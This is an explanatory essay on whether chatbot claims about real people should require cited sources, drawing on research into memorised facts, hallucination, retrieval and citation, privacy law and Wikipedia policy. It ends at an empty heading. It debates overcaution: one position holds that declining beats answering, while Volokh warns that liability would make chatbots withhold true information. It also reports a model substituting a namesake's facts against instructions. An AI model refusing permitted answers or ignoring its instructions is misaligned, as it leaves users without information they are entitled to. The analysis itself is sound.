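# Should AI answers about real people come from cited sources instead of the model's memory?

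## How a language model comes to make a claim about a person

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to ask about other people, perhaps a politician, a job applicant or a new doctor. The model can answer from parametric memory, which is what it can state from its training alone, or through retrieval, in which the system fetches documents or database entries when the question arrives and gives them to the model to read. Commercial chatbots now use both. Some people argue that a chatbot should make a claim about a real, named person only if it can point to a source that the reader can open.

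### What training leaves behind

During training, the model predicts the next piece of a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the real continuation slightly more likely. A fact about a person gets into the weights because it helps to predict sentences about that person, not because someone entered it.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this process in small models. They invented a population of people, gave each one a name and six attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained the models on biographies in varied wording. The models first learned general patterns, such as what a birth date looks like and which universities are common. Performance then stalled at the best level possible without information about any individual.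 The stall lasted longer when there were more people, and only after it ended did the models begin to link names to the right attributes. The mechanism resembles a look-up table. Early layers combine the parts of a name into one internal pattern, later layers use that pattern to retrieve stored attributes, and a final step selects the attribute that fits the sentence.

A language model rarely learns a fact from a single mention. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers added fictional facts to the training data. Each encounter with a fact changed the model's weights slightly, and the change faded unless the fact came up again. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. Varied wording also helps. In *Physics of Language Models*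 (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model can reproduce a training sentence exactly and still fail to answer a question about its content. In the same series, models that had seen each invented person's biography in a single wording answered 9.7% of questions correctly, compared with over 96% for models that had seen five wordings per person with the sentences shuffled.

All these adjustments change the same weights, and nothing in the finished model marks which document contributed what. The model therefore keeps no provenance, meaning a record that another person can follow from a claim back to its source. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-LMLM* that facts in the weights are entangled with the model's representation of language itself, which makes a single fact hard to attribute, edit or remove. The strategies that Claude learns in training also "arrive inscrutable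 to us, the model's developers", according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

Researchers can try to trace a model's statement back to its training documents. Some methods estimate how strongly each document shifted the model's weights toward a given answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested such methods on made-up facts, so they knew exactly which documents the model had learned each one from. When one document stated a fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When fifty documents stated it, TRAK recovered fewer than 10% of them. Two changes to the scoring raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. Keyword search, which looks for similar text without using the model, also did well on this test.

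*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) set a harder task, using 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles and questions in disguised wording. Its best method placed a correct article among its top ten candidates 52% of the time, on average across nine models. Both teams worked from a closed list of candidate documents. A commercial model's training text is far larger and mostly unpublished, so a source found this way would be an informed guess about where the claim came from.

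### Why a fluent answer proves little

In the first phase that Zucchet and colleagues describe, a model can already write a well-formed sentence giving anyone a birth date. It learns the grammar and the range of plausible dates from text about people in general, but it has to learn a particular person's birth date from text about that person. A reader cannot see whether it has done so. In the same experiments, models began making overconfident predictions about people who never appeared in training at the same time as they acquired correct knowledge about those who did.

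In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

Their explanation compares writing with a simpler job, sorting true statements from false ones. Take a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Kalai and colleagues prove that

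error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − (calibration gap).

The calibration gap measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, and the paper argues that it is small after basic training. For birthdays, the bound's middle term, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, is also small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a birthday never occurred in the training text, no pattern reveals it. Sorting right dates from wrong ones is then close to a coin toss, with an error rate near one half, so the lower bound on the error rate in writing approaches one. Similarly, if 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

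These bounds apply to a model that has had only basic training. Further training can teach it to abstain, which means declining to answer when it lacks adequate knowledge or evidence. But most tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

Language models carry an internal signal of whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, located such signals for entities such as athletes and films. Altering these signals could make a model refuse questions about a known entity or invent attributes for an unknown one. The signal can also cause errors when no one alters it. VentureBeat reported that, according to Anthropic's research on Claude, the model declines to answer by default, and a familiar name switches that default off. If the model learned the name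 but not the fact, it may invent an answer.

### One question, followed through a search

Suppose a user asks where Nora Haldwick studied and whether she still works for the port. Haldwick is a fictional engineer at a harbour authority who shares her name with a famous swimmer, also fictional.

The first step is deciding whether to search. In most systems, the model does this through its output, by either starting its answer or writing a request to a search tool. If it starts its answer, everything about Haldwick comes from memory. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 prompts, which covered general topics and left out personal information. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Operators can change how often a model searches. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the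 standing instructions of GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. Developers can also remove the choice by using an OpenAI interface that always searches before it responds.

Next, the chatbot sends search queries. Amani and colleagues found that chatbots usually send several, taking most of the words from the conversation and, in later rounds, from earlier results. A small share of words came from neither, presumably from memory, and that share grew from round to round. A model might add "Olympic" to Haldwick's name and get results about the wrong woman. Microsoft offers a simple mode that passes the user's question straight to the search tool, so the model can't add words from memory. In its more elaborate mode, the model manages the search, reads the results and decides whether to continue.

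The search tool then returns pages. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a version in which each result consists of a title, an address and a snippet of text. The model's memory cannot change what the search index holds, but it can influence which results the model treats as relevant. The index is also skewed toward some sources. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube were among the most frequent sources for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's results. An engineer mentioned publicly only in a trade magazine may appear in one chatbot's results but not in another's.

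The model's memory is hardest to keep out when it writes the answer. Ordinary retrieval gives the model pages to read but doesn't remove the facts stored in its weights, though a few experimental models are built to keep facts outside the weights. Suppose the search finds a profile of Haldwick that covers her work on the harbour wall but omits her university. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested almost exactly this situation, although their models labelled short texts and did not search the web. They attached the names of 995 public figures to descriptions of ordinary people and told three commercial models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied.

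When the text contradicted facts about the famous person, all three models followed the text. When the text omitted the occupation, age or country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered that they could not determine it. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation in 17% of cases, the age bracket in 15% and the country in 7%. Given only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, it classed her as an entertainer. An instruction promising a bonus for specific answers raised the rate for occupations to 29%, and a one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a famous name lowered it to zero. Of the labels drawn from memory, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so a fact-checker using an encyclopedia would have accepted nearly all of them. In the same way, an answer about Haldwick would give the swimmer's university.

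Last, the system attaches citations. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a sentence about the birth of the mathematician Claude Shannon is stored with the cited passage and the address and title of its page. OpenAI requires developers who display search results to make the citations visible and clickable. The model's memory can still enter at this step, because a model can write a web address that no search returned. Amani and colleagues put such addresses at no more than about 5% of those cited. They also found that some claims in search-based answers matched none of the retrieved pages.

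### Having a source, showing it, and being right about what it says

People who ask for "sourced" answers may mean any of three things. The weakest is that a source exists, such as a document that states where Haldwick studied. A claim recalled from memory can meet this requirement even if neither the user nor the chatbot knows which document it is. The second is that the answer shows a source the reader can open. The third is citation support, where the cited page states or implies the claim.

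An answer can meet one requirement and fail another. If the chatbot repeats a detail from Haldwick's profile without a link, the claim is grounded, meaning that it follows from a document the system retrieved, but the reader cannot check it. If the chatbot cites the port's staff page for a sentence about her degree, and the page does not mention a degree, the reader sees a source that does not support the claim. If the staff page still lists Haldwick two years after she left, the claim that she works there is false even though the chatbot links to a page that supports it.

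What a reader can learn from a citation also depends on when the system adds it. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) distinguishes systems that produce text and citations together from systems that write a draft first and add or check citations in a second pass. In the first kind, the model has the pages available as it writes, so a cited page may have shaped the sentence, though this isn't guaranteed. In the second, the sentence may come from memory, and the system then looks for a page that agrees with it. That page can be good evidence for the claim, but it cannot show where the claim came from, and a system searching for agreement may pick a page about the swimmer.

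Fetching documents before writing is the more common design. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, found it in 58% of the methods that draw on outside documents, against 18% that look for evidence after writing. Adding citations after writing does not perform worse overall. In the comparison by Saxena and colleagues, mostly on one small model and on general and scientific questions, human reviewers found every claim properly backed in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and in 69% of answers with citations produced during writing. On a fact-checking dataset, citing during writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but supplied only 27% of the citations it should have, against 74% for citing afterwards. Giving the model retrieved documents improved both designs more than anything else.

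### Why people are a special case

A false statement about a person can do more harm than a wrong figure for the height of a bridge, which embarrasses whoever repeats it. A nurse can lose a job because of a false statement that they have a criminal record. The person harmed is usually not the one who asked the question and may never see the answer.

Names are an unreliable way to look people up, because many people share one and a model may treat an unfamiliar name as familiar. Wang and Song asked three models whether they recognised names the researchers had put together as controls, and told them not to guess. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise 5% of them as the name of a specific person, GPT-5.6 Luna 15% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20%.

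Facts about people also go out of date as people change jobs, marry, move, and win appeals, but a model's weights stay the same until the developer trains it again. Further training can add new people, but in the small models that Zucchet and colleagues studied, it quickly damaged what the models had learned about others.

Most people have little written about them. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models, without search, what they could say about named people, each identified by role and field. They counted a person as recognised only if the model gave a specific, correct fact that it could not have guessed from the question. The recognition rate was above 95% for Nobel laureates, 40% for working researchers, 12% for gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 9% for people credited on the GPT-5 technical report. Among computer science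 professors, it was 64% for those in the United States and 26% for those in India. Some models never declined to answer and confidently made up facts. Everyone in these groups has a professional record in print, which most people do not have.

In ordinary terms, a public figure is someone whose office, work or pursuit of attention makes part of their life a matter of general interest, such as a minister, a film star or the head of a large company. A private individual has no such role. Many people fall in between, such as a town councillor, a teacher in a viral video, or Haldwick after her one interview. The distinction can also apply within one person's life, since a minister's votes are public business but their medical history usually is not.

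Neither category determines how much a model has stored about a person, as the GPT-5 authors show, but it has usually stored the least about private individuals. Search does not fully make up for that. Thousands of pages contradict a false claim about a minister, whereas a search for a private individual may return a single page. If that page is old or about a namesake, the results may contain nothing else to contradict it.

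## Four positions on whether a source should be required

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him, it replied that he was a convicted murderer. According to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by the European privacy group noyb, the answer said he had killed two of his children, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

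Hardly anyone would defend ChatGPT's answer about Holmen, but people disagree about the remedy. Some think ChatGPT should have cited a source for the story or declined to answer. Others would let a chatbot answer from memory as long as it searches when it is unsure and warns readers about mistakes. Data protection advocates want the false material removed from the model itself. Privacy theorists ask what a chatbot should do when, unlike in Holmen's case, the damaging story is true and a good source supports it.

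### Requiring a source

The strictest rule would bar a chatbot from making any claim about a named person unless it cites a page that supports the claim.

Under this rule, a chatbot should not make a claim about a real person without a source. The argument for it is that a reader can't tell a remembered fact from an invented one, and the person described is rarely there to object. With a citation, the reader can check the page, and the person can find out who published the claim and ask for a correction. Giving no answer also does less harm than making a false accusation, because a reader who gets no answer can look elsewhere, while one who gets a confident answer has little reason to.

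An earlier complaint by the same privacy group came close to this conclusion. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Max Schrems, the group's founder, confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that he was that figure. ChatGPT's answers never indicated that it lacked the date, and OpenAI did not disclose where the wrong one came from.

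noyb accepted that errors might be tolerable when a student uses ChatGPT for homework, but not when the answer is about a person. If a system cannot produce accurate and transparent results, its lawyer Maartje de Graaf said, it "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". De Graaf did not ask for a link beside every sentence. Even so, a model that answers from memory would fail this test when its answers are right, because it can't show where they came from.

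The computer scientists Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) made a more general version of the argument in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* They argued that models should name their sources, as students and journalists have to, and that this should be compulsory in some circumstances. In their view, whether a text needs a citation depends on whether its source is already obvious and whether it states something objectively true or false.

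If a user pastes in the CV of Nora Haldwick, the fictional harbour engineer, and asks for a summary, the summary needs no citation because the source is obvious. If the user instead asks where she studied, the answer needs one. The opinion that she is hard to work with would need none, which is an awkward gap in a rule meant to protect people, since an opinion can also lead to someone losing a job.

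Shaier and colleagues wanted models to cite their own training data. They objected to search-based systems because these are slower, need constant access to the documents, reveal nothing about how the model works and do badly in languages with few reliable texts. However, tracing a claim back to training documents is still unreliable even in small controlled tests, so for now requiring a source means requiring the system to search for one.

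Such a rule also needs a definition of support. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) supplied one, called Attributable to Identified Sources, in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Human raters judge in two stages whether a given source supports what the model wrote, and the team tested this procedure on conversations, summaries and descriptions of tables. A sentence that accurately repeats an error from a newspaper article would still pass.

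Shaier and colleagues, who support the proposal, warn that readers trust a text more when it has a citation, that few readers will check the citation, and that no automated system is likely to cite correctly every time. Requiring a link without checking that the page supports the claim could therefore make a false accusation more convincing. They also point out that training data may include private material, such as patient records, which a model could cite.

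### What Wikipedia's editors do with unsourced claims

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have worked under a similar rule for years. The site's policy on biographies of living persons requires an inline citation to a reliable, published source for every quotation and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Editors must remove contentious material about a living person immediately if it has no source or a poor one, without discussing it first, even if the material is flattering. Anyone who wants to restore it must supply the evidence.

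Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, argued for this approach in 2006 in messages headed "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information". Editors often mark a doubtful sentence with the tag "citation needed". When a suspicious statement would be libellous if false, Wales asked them to delete it instead and raise the question on the article's discussion page.

Wikipedia normally limits how often an editor may undo other people's changes to a page, but that limit does not apply to these removals. Administrators can also lock a page or block users who persistently break the policy. Biographies with no sources at all fall under a separate policy on proposed deletion of biographies of living people. An editor tags the article, and nobody may remove the tag until the article has a reliable source for at least one statement about the person. If nobody adds one within seven days,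 the article may be deleted.

Editors also have to judge the source. They may not rely on tabloid journalism alone, or on blogs and social media posts by anyone other than the subject. They have to watch for circular reporting, in which a news outlet copies a claim from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the outlet as evidence for it. They must also remove contentious material that rests on an editor's own synthesis of several sources.

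A chatbot would have particular trouble with the ban on synthesis, because combining pages is most of what it does after a search. Suppose one page reports that Haldwick left the port in March, and another reports that auditors found money missing there in April. A chatbot could put both facts in one sentence, each with an accurate citation, and imply something neither page states. On Wikipedia, an editor would have to remove that sentence.

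The policy is a weaker precedent for AI than it first seems. It requires citations only for quotations and for claims about a person that someone disputes or probably would dispute. One source for one statement is enough for a biography to survive the seven-day procedure.

Wikipedia's policy also depends on other people seeing the page, because anyone who reads an article can delete a sentence from it. A chatbot writes a new answer for one user, with no editor watching. Software would have to check the answer before it appeared and decide which claims are contentious and which sources are reliable, and Wikipedia's own editors argue about both.

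### Allowing memory, with safeguards

A more permissive rule than mandatory citation would let a chatbot state well-known facts from memory, search when it is unsure, and carry a warning that it makes mistakes. It could then say who wrote the Harry Potter books without looking anything up, while a strict citation rule would require it to find a page first or refuse. Models tend to be most reliable about the people who appear most often in their training text. Searching takes time and can return a page about a different person with the same name.

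Memory can also protect a reader from a bad source. A survey question in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks whether a chatbot should keep its answer when it has correctly said that New York State has 62 counties and then finds a source that gives 72. A hoax page announcing a minister's resignation could pose the same problem. A chatbot that has to follow its source would repeat the hoax, while one that may use its memory could at least report a conflict. But the survey question stipulates that the first answer is correct, and a model often can't verify that about its own answer, since the minister may have resigned that morning.

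In *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson responded that Holmen's complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved accuracy by adding online search. noyb confirms that ChatGPT now searches the internet when someone asks who a person is, and that it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. But this safeguard works only if the model searches, and some models search far less often than others.

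Google has made the most public defence of the idea that an AI answer can be good enough without being right every time. In 2026 a Munich court ruled against Google after its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, falsely tied two publishing companies to scams. Google says that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate, and that every search feature sometimes misreads a page or misses its context (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). It also told the court that users largely know that AI text is unreliable and can check the linked sources (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026).

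Google defended the principle that general accuracy, a warning and a chance to check are enough. It was not defending answers from memory as such, since AI Overviews come with links. The court rejected the principle. By So's account, it held that a reader's ability to do more research did not excuse a summary that read as complete in itself, and it observed that Google was describing its own feature as largely untrustworthy. None of the linked pages contained the accusations, but only a reader who opened them would have found that out.

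Google's claim that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate also depends on which searches are counted. An accuracy rate averages over all kinds of searches, including those for opening hours and capital cities. It may describe the product fairly, but it is no comfort to someone the product has called a fraudster. The average is also disputed. An analysis for the *New York Times* found about nine in ten AI Overviews correct, and Google replied that the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) reports that some technologists consider the summaries reasonably accurate, while others worry that the average person may not realise they need checking.

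The best argument for tolerating some error comes from Eugene Volokh, a law professor who is not sure that companies should avoid liability for it. He considered what would happen if people could sue AI companies for negligence over false statements in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy blog from the early days of GPT-4. Juries might side with injured individuals, and even lawsuits that the companies won would be expensive. Companies would then limit what their models write, especially about real people, and users would lose accurate information along with the false. Large companies could absorb the costs more easily than new ones.

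A company also could not easily limit its caution to private individuals. A reporter knows whether a story is about a senator or a shopkeeper, but Volokh doubted that an AI system could reliably tell, so its answers about public officials would become more cautious too. In a related post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that it would be a real loss if AI programs had to become much less useful to prevent libel, though he found the question of negligence hard and saw much to be said on both sides. His argument is about liability, but it also applies to a citation rule, because the person asking loses out whenever a chatbot withholds a true statement because it found no page to cite.

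Volokh also suggested narrower precautions in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. A program could check that a quotation exists before printing it, or stop using quotation marks. It could also recheck any output that seems to accuse someone of misconduct. When Volokh asked ChatGPT for law professors with criminal convictions, its answer included a claim that a real professor had faced allegations of plagiarism. When Volokh asked for details, its next answer was that there had been no such allegations. If a follow-up question exposes the error, the program could run that question automatically before showing its answer. Volokh tested a model that is now several generations old, but accusations could be checked more strictly than other claims with any model.

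### Erasing the data first

Data protection advocates say search did not solve Holmen's problem. It changed ChatGPT's answers about him, but the false material may still be in the model. noyb argues that he currently cannot be certain it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

They base their argument on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which requires personal data to be accurate and gives people rights to correct and delete it. noyb holds that these duties apply to the data a company stores as much as to the data it shows. A citation, a warning or a filter affects only what the company shows, so if the model's weights contain personal data, adding links to answers does not by itself meet these duties. Kleanthi Sardeli, another of the group's lawyers, accuses AI companies of hiding false information from users while continuing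 to process it internally.

There is also a practical reason to want removal. Someone may use the same model without search, or phrase a question in a way that gets past the filter. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that filters and retrieval leave memorised content in the model and may not stop it from leaking out. Filters can also block too much. When Schrems asked OpenAI to remove his wrong birthday, the company replied that it could not block the date without blocking everything else about him, according to noyb.

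People in Europe already have a version of this right against search engines. Since a 2014 ruling by the EU's highest court, they have been able to ask a search engine to drop particular pages from the results for their name. Staufer reports that Google receives about 47,000 such requests a month, 84% of them from private individuals. The remedy works because a search engine can delete an entry from its index of other people's pages, but a language model has no such entry to delete.

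Before anyone can remove a person's data from a model, they have to find out what data it contains. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, which researchers call the forget set. Most unlearning methods take this set as given. Staufer proposes treating a link between a person, a property and a value as personal data if a model has learned it well enough for someone to recover it by questioning. For example, the link might connect Haldwick, "university" and the name of the place where she studied.

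On this definition, the murders ChatGPT attributed to Holmen may not have been in the model at all. His home town and the number of his children may have been, since the answer got them right. ChatGPT seems to have made up the murders as it wrote, much as another model gave three different wrong birthdays for the same researcher. Deleting stored facts doesn't prevent such inventions. It could even make matters worse, because a model that has lost its stored facts about a person may still guess. Erasure therefore has to come with training that teaches the model to abstain. noyb seems to allow for this in its complaint, since it asks the regulator to order both deletion of the defamatory output and further training to eliminate inaccurate results. According to noyb, the case was still pending twenty months after it began.

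Regulators disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Staufer explains that the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark hold that a model learns statistical relationships between fragments of text and does not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that companies must assess whether someone could reasonably extract the data. If Hamburg and Denmark are right, the legal argument for erasing anything from the weights loses its main premise, though the argument about leaks remains.

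### Judging by context

A chatbot can harm someone with a true statement from a reliable source, as well as with claims that are false or that nobody can check. A citation makes the harm from a true statement worse because it removes any doubt that the statement is true.

The theory that privacy scholars most often apply to this problem is contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Even a critical essay, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, describes it as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that information always moves within some setting, such as a hospital, a friendship or a job interview, and that each setting has norms about who may learn what. She rejected the idea that information is either private or public. A doctor who tells a patient's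 employer about the patient's illness passes on the same true information the patient shared, but breaks the norms under which the patient shared it. The theory draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that different spheres of life have their own standards of justice.

Judging a flow of information requires specifying five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes from sender to recipient. Nissenbaum calls these terms the transmission principle, and examples include confidentiality, consent and legal compulsion. Changing any of the five can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

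Suppose Nora Haldwick stole a coat when she was nineteen. She pleaded guilty and paid a fine, and the court kept the paper file in its basement, where anyone could ask to see it. Twenty-five years later, the court scans its old files and puts them online. When Haldwick applies to rent a flat, the landlord asks a chatbot what she is like. The chatbot finds the file, uses her date of birth to confirm that it has the right person, and reports the conviction with a link. The claim is true and supported by the official record.

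By Nissenbaum's standard, several things have changed. Haldwick is still the subject of the information, but as a tenant instead of a defendant. The sender was a court clerk who handed over one file on request, and is now a chatbot that gathers whatever it can find. The recipient was a reporter, a lawyer or a curious citizen who had come to the courthouse, and is now someone with power over where she lives. The terms have changed most. The court opened its files so that the public could see how it treated defendants, but the landlord did not ask about the court or even about a crime.

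The judgment changes with the circumstances, even when the type of information and the source stay the same. A historian studying how the court sentenced teenagers could reasonably ask a chatbot for the same file. If Haldwick ran for mayor on a promise to jail shoplifters, voters would have a claim to know about the coat.

Legal scholars worried about online court records long before chatbots could read them. In *Information Flows in Online Court Records*, Hood and Nissenbaum (2013) use "practical obscurity" to describe most American court records before they became electronic. Anyone could read them in principle, but they were hard to find, search or pass on. *Privacy and Court Records* adds that people used to consider the harm from disclosing these records insignificant for this reason, although the files contain social security numbers and the names of sexual assault victims.

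Bailey and Burkell argue in the *Ottawa Law Review* that having to visit the courthouse imposed some inconvenience and some personal accountability, and that unrestricted online access removes both. They would make personal information about parties and witnesses somewhat harder to get, since they think it adds little to the transparency of the courts. A chatbot removes even the effort of a web search, and can give people this information when they weren't looking for it.

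Wikipedia has adopted much of this view alongside its citation rule. Its policy on biographies of living persons sets a standard for including personal information that is "higher than mere existence of a reliable source that could be verified". Editors may not use court records to support claims about a living person, or public records that give details such as home addresses and traffic citations. For people who are not well known, editors should include only what is relevant to the reason Wikipedia mentions them, so an article about the harbour wall would leave out Haldwick's fine.

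The theory's most serious opponents also care about privacy. *Electronic Court Record Access* (2014) defends neutrality, a deliberate and central part of American policy on access to public information since the civil rights era, and argues that attention to context endangers it. Neutrality matters because an official who may ask why someone wants a file can also refuse people whose reasons the official dislikes. If a chatbot decides which true facts from the public record each user may have, a private company takes over that power, and a user who gets an incomplete answer may never find out.

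A chatbot would also have trouble applying the five-part test. It can usually identify the type of information it has found and whom it concerns, but often not who is asking or why, and the landlord could falsely claim to be a historian.

### Which positions can be combined

A source requirement combines easily with a test of context. The requirement removes claims that lack evidence, and the test then removes some that have it. Wikipedia applies both. Archivists have reason to do the same, since they already record the provenance of their collections. In *Of Provenance and Privacy*, Bingo uses Nissenbaum's theory to extend the idea of provenance, so that the circumstances in which people made and used a record help determine who should see it now. Bingo argues that archivists can then consider how a record should circulate, rather than only whether to open or close it. A chatbot could similarly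 provide Haldwick's file to a user who asks about that court case and leave it out of a general description of her.

Erasure and citation can also support each other, but only in a different kind of model. A limited memory language model fetches facts from an external database instead of storing them in its weights. Feldman and colleagues built one in which each database entry is linked to its source document. Before training, software marks the factual phrases in the training text. Training then doesn't reward the model for predicting those phrases, so it does little to make the model memorise them. The model learns instead to signal where a fact belongs in a sentence, and the system searches the database and inserts the closest match.

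With such a model, an operator could show a reader where a claim came from and could delete the claim by deleting its database entry, without changing the model's weights. Feldman and colleagues built a database of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, but their models are tiny by commercial standards, with at most 360 million weights. The design also depends on the marking software, because if the software misses a fact about a person, the model trains on that fact in the ordinary way and may memorise it.

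Even so, citation conflicts somewhat with erasure. A reader can check a claim only if the cited page still exists, so a developer may archive pages to keep its citations working. The developer then holds more personal data, and a person who wants that data erased will want the archive deleted too.

The rule that every claim needs a source contradicts the rule that well-known facts do not, but each could apply to different kinds of claims. A chatbot could state from memory that a minister holds office and still need a source before it accuses the minister of taking bribes. Volokh's proposal to recheck accusations and Wikipedia's focus on contentious material resemble this compromise. The requirement could instead depend on the person, with a source needed for every claim about a private individual. That would protect Haldwick better, but Volokh doubts whether a system can tell who is a private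 individual.

A developer could erase people's data on request and still let the model answer questions about others from memory. It could remove Holmen's data, for example, and keep the model's knowledge of ministers and film stars. Someone who believes a company may never keep personal data in a model's weights could not accept this arrangement.

### What is in dispute

Many of these disagreements depend on factual questions. How often do models make false claims about people when they answer from memory, and does search help as much with questions about a harbour engineer as with questions about a minister? When a chatbot cites a page, how often does the page support the claim? Does correcting a false web page also change chatbots' answers? It is also unclear whether a developer can remove one person's data from a trained model without damaging the rest, and whether an outsider could confirm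 the removal. Someone would also have to show that a chatbot can judge context from the little it knows about the user, and that other people can check its decisions.

Better evidence would not settle the remaining disagreements. People differ over how many useful answers they would give up to prevent one false accusation, and over whether a minister should have to tolerate more errors than an engineer. They also disagree about who should check claims. Google would leave much of the checking to the reader, whereas Wikipedia puts the burden on whoever adds the claim. Other open questions are whether a falsehood that stays in a model's weights and never reaches a reader wrongs the person it is about, and whether Haldwick's landlord should learn of her conviction from a chatbot if it is a matter of public record.

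## How often answers about people are wrong, from memory and with search

Search removes most of the errors that a model makes on short factual questions about people. The clearest evidence comes from PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test of questions and publicly available facts about people. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), one of the safety documents OpenAI publishes with its models, reports each model's accuracy (the share of questions it answers correctly) and hallucination rate (the share it answers incorrectly).

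OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly and 33% incorrectly from memory, according to a table that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied from the model's original system card. OpenAI reported that with web browsing, o3 answered 96.6% correctly and 2.4% incorrectly.

| Model | Browsing | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | off | 47% | 16% | 37% |
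| o3 | off | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | off | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| o3 | on | 96.6% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| ChatGPT agent | on | 94.3% | 4.3% | 1.4% |

The remaining questions are presumably ones the model declined to answer. Of the questions each model did answer from memory, o1 got about 25% wrong and o3 about 36%. When the unanswered questions are included in the total, o1 looks twice as reliable as o3 because it left so many unanswered.

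PersonQA favours search because every question rests on a public fact, so there is normally a page to find. For someone like Nora Haldwick, there often isn't one. Willison could find no further details about the test, so outsiders can't tell how many questions are about film stars and how many are about people known only in their own trade. PersonQA's answer key may also contain mistakes. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent's more thorough research exposed possible flaws in the grading of SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 general questions, including cases where Wikipedia may have been wrong.

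### From single facts to whole biographies

FActScore, a test from 2023, measures errors in longer answers, which are usually what people want when they look up a new doctor or a job applicant. The model writes a person's biography, software splits it into short claims, and a checker compares each claim with Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, so a true claim that Wikipedia leaves out counts against the model. The test can only cover people who have a Wikipedia article.

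OpenAI still used FActScore in 2025, and published charts of the results with its *GPT-5 System Card*. Without browsing, seven models had error rates from 3.7% to 37.7%, according to the chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With browsing, five models had error rates from 1.0% to 5.7%, according to *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model of that release, was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. By then the best models were so close to a perfect score that FActScore could no longer be used to tell them apart, at least for people with a Wikipedia article.

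Models did worse in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers answers to the kinds of questions ChatGPT users ask, on all subjects. With browsing on, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong and 12.7% of o3's. o3 got only 2.4% of PersonQA wrong with browsing. The 12.7% is a share of claims and the 2.4% is a share of whole questions, but a low error rate on PersonQA clearly doesn't carry over to everything a chatbot writes after a search.

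### What newer system cards report

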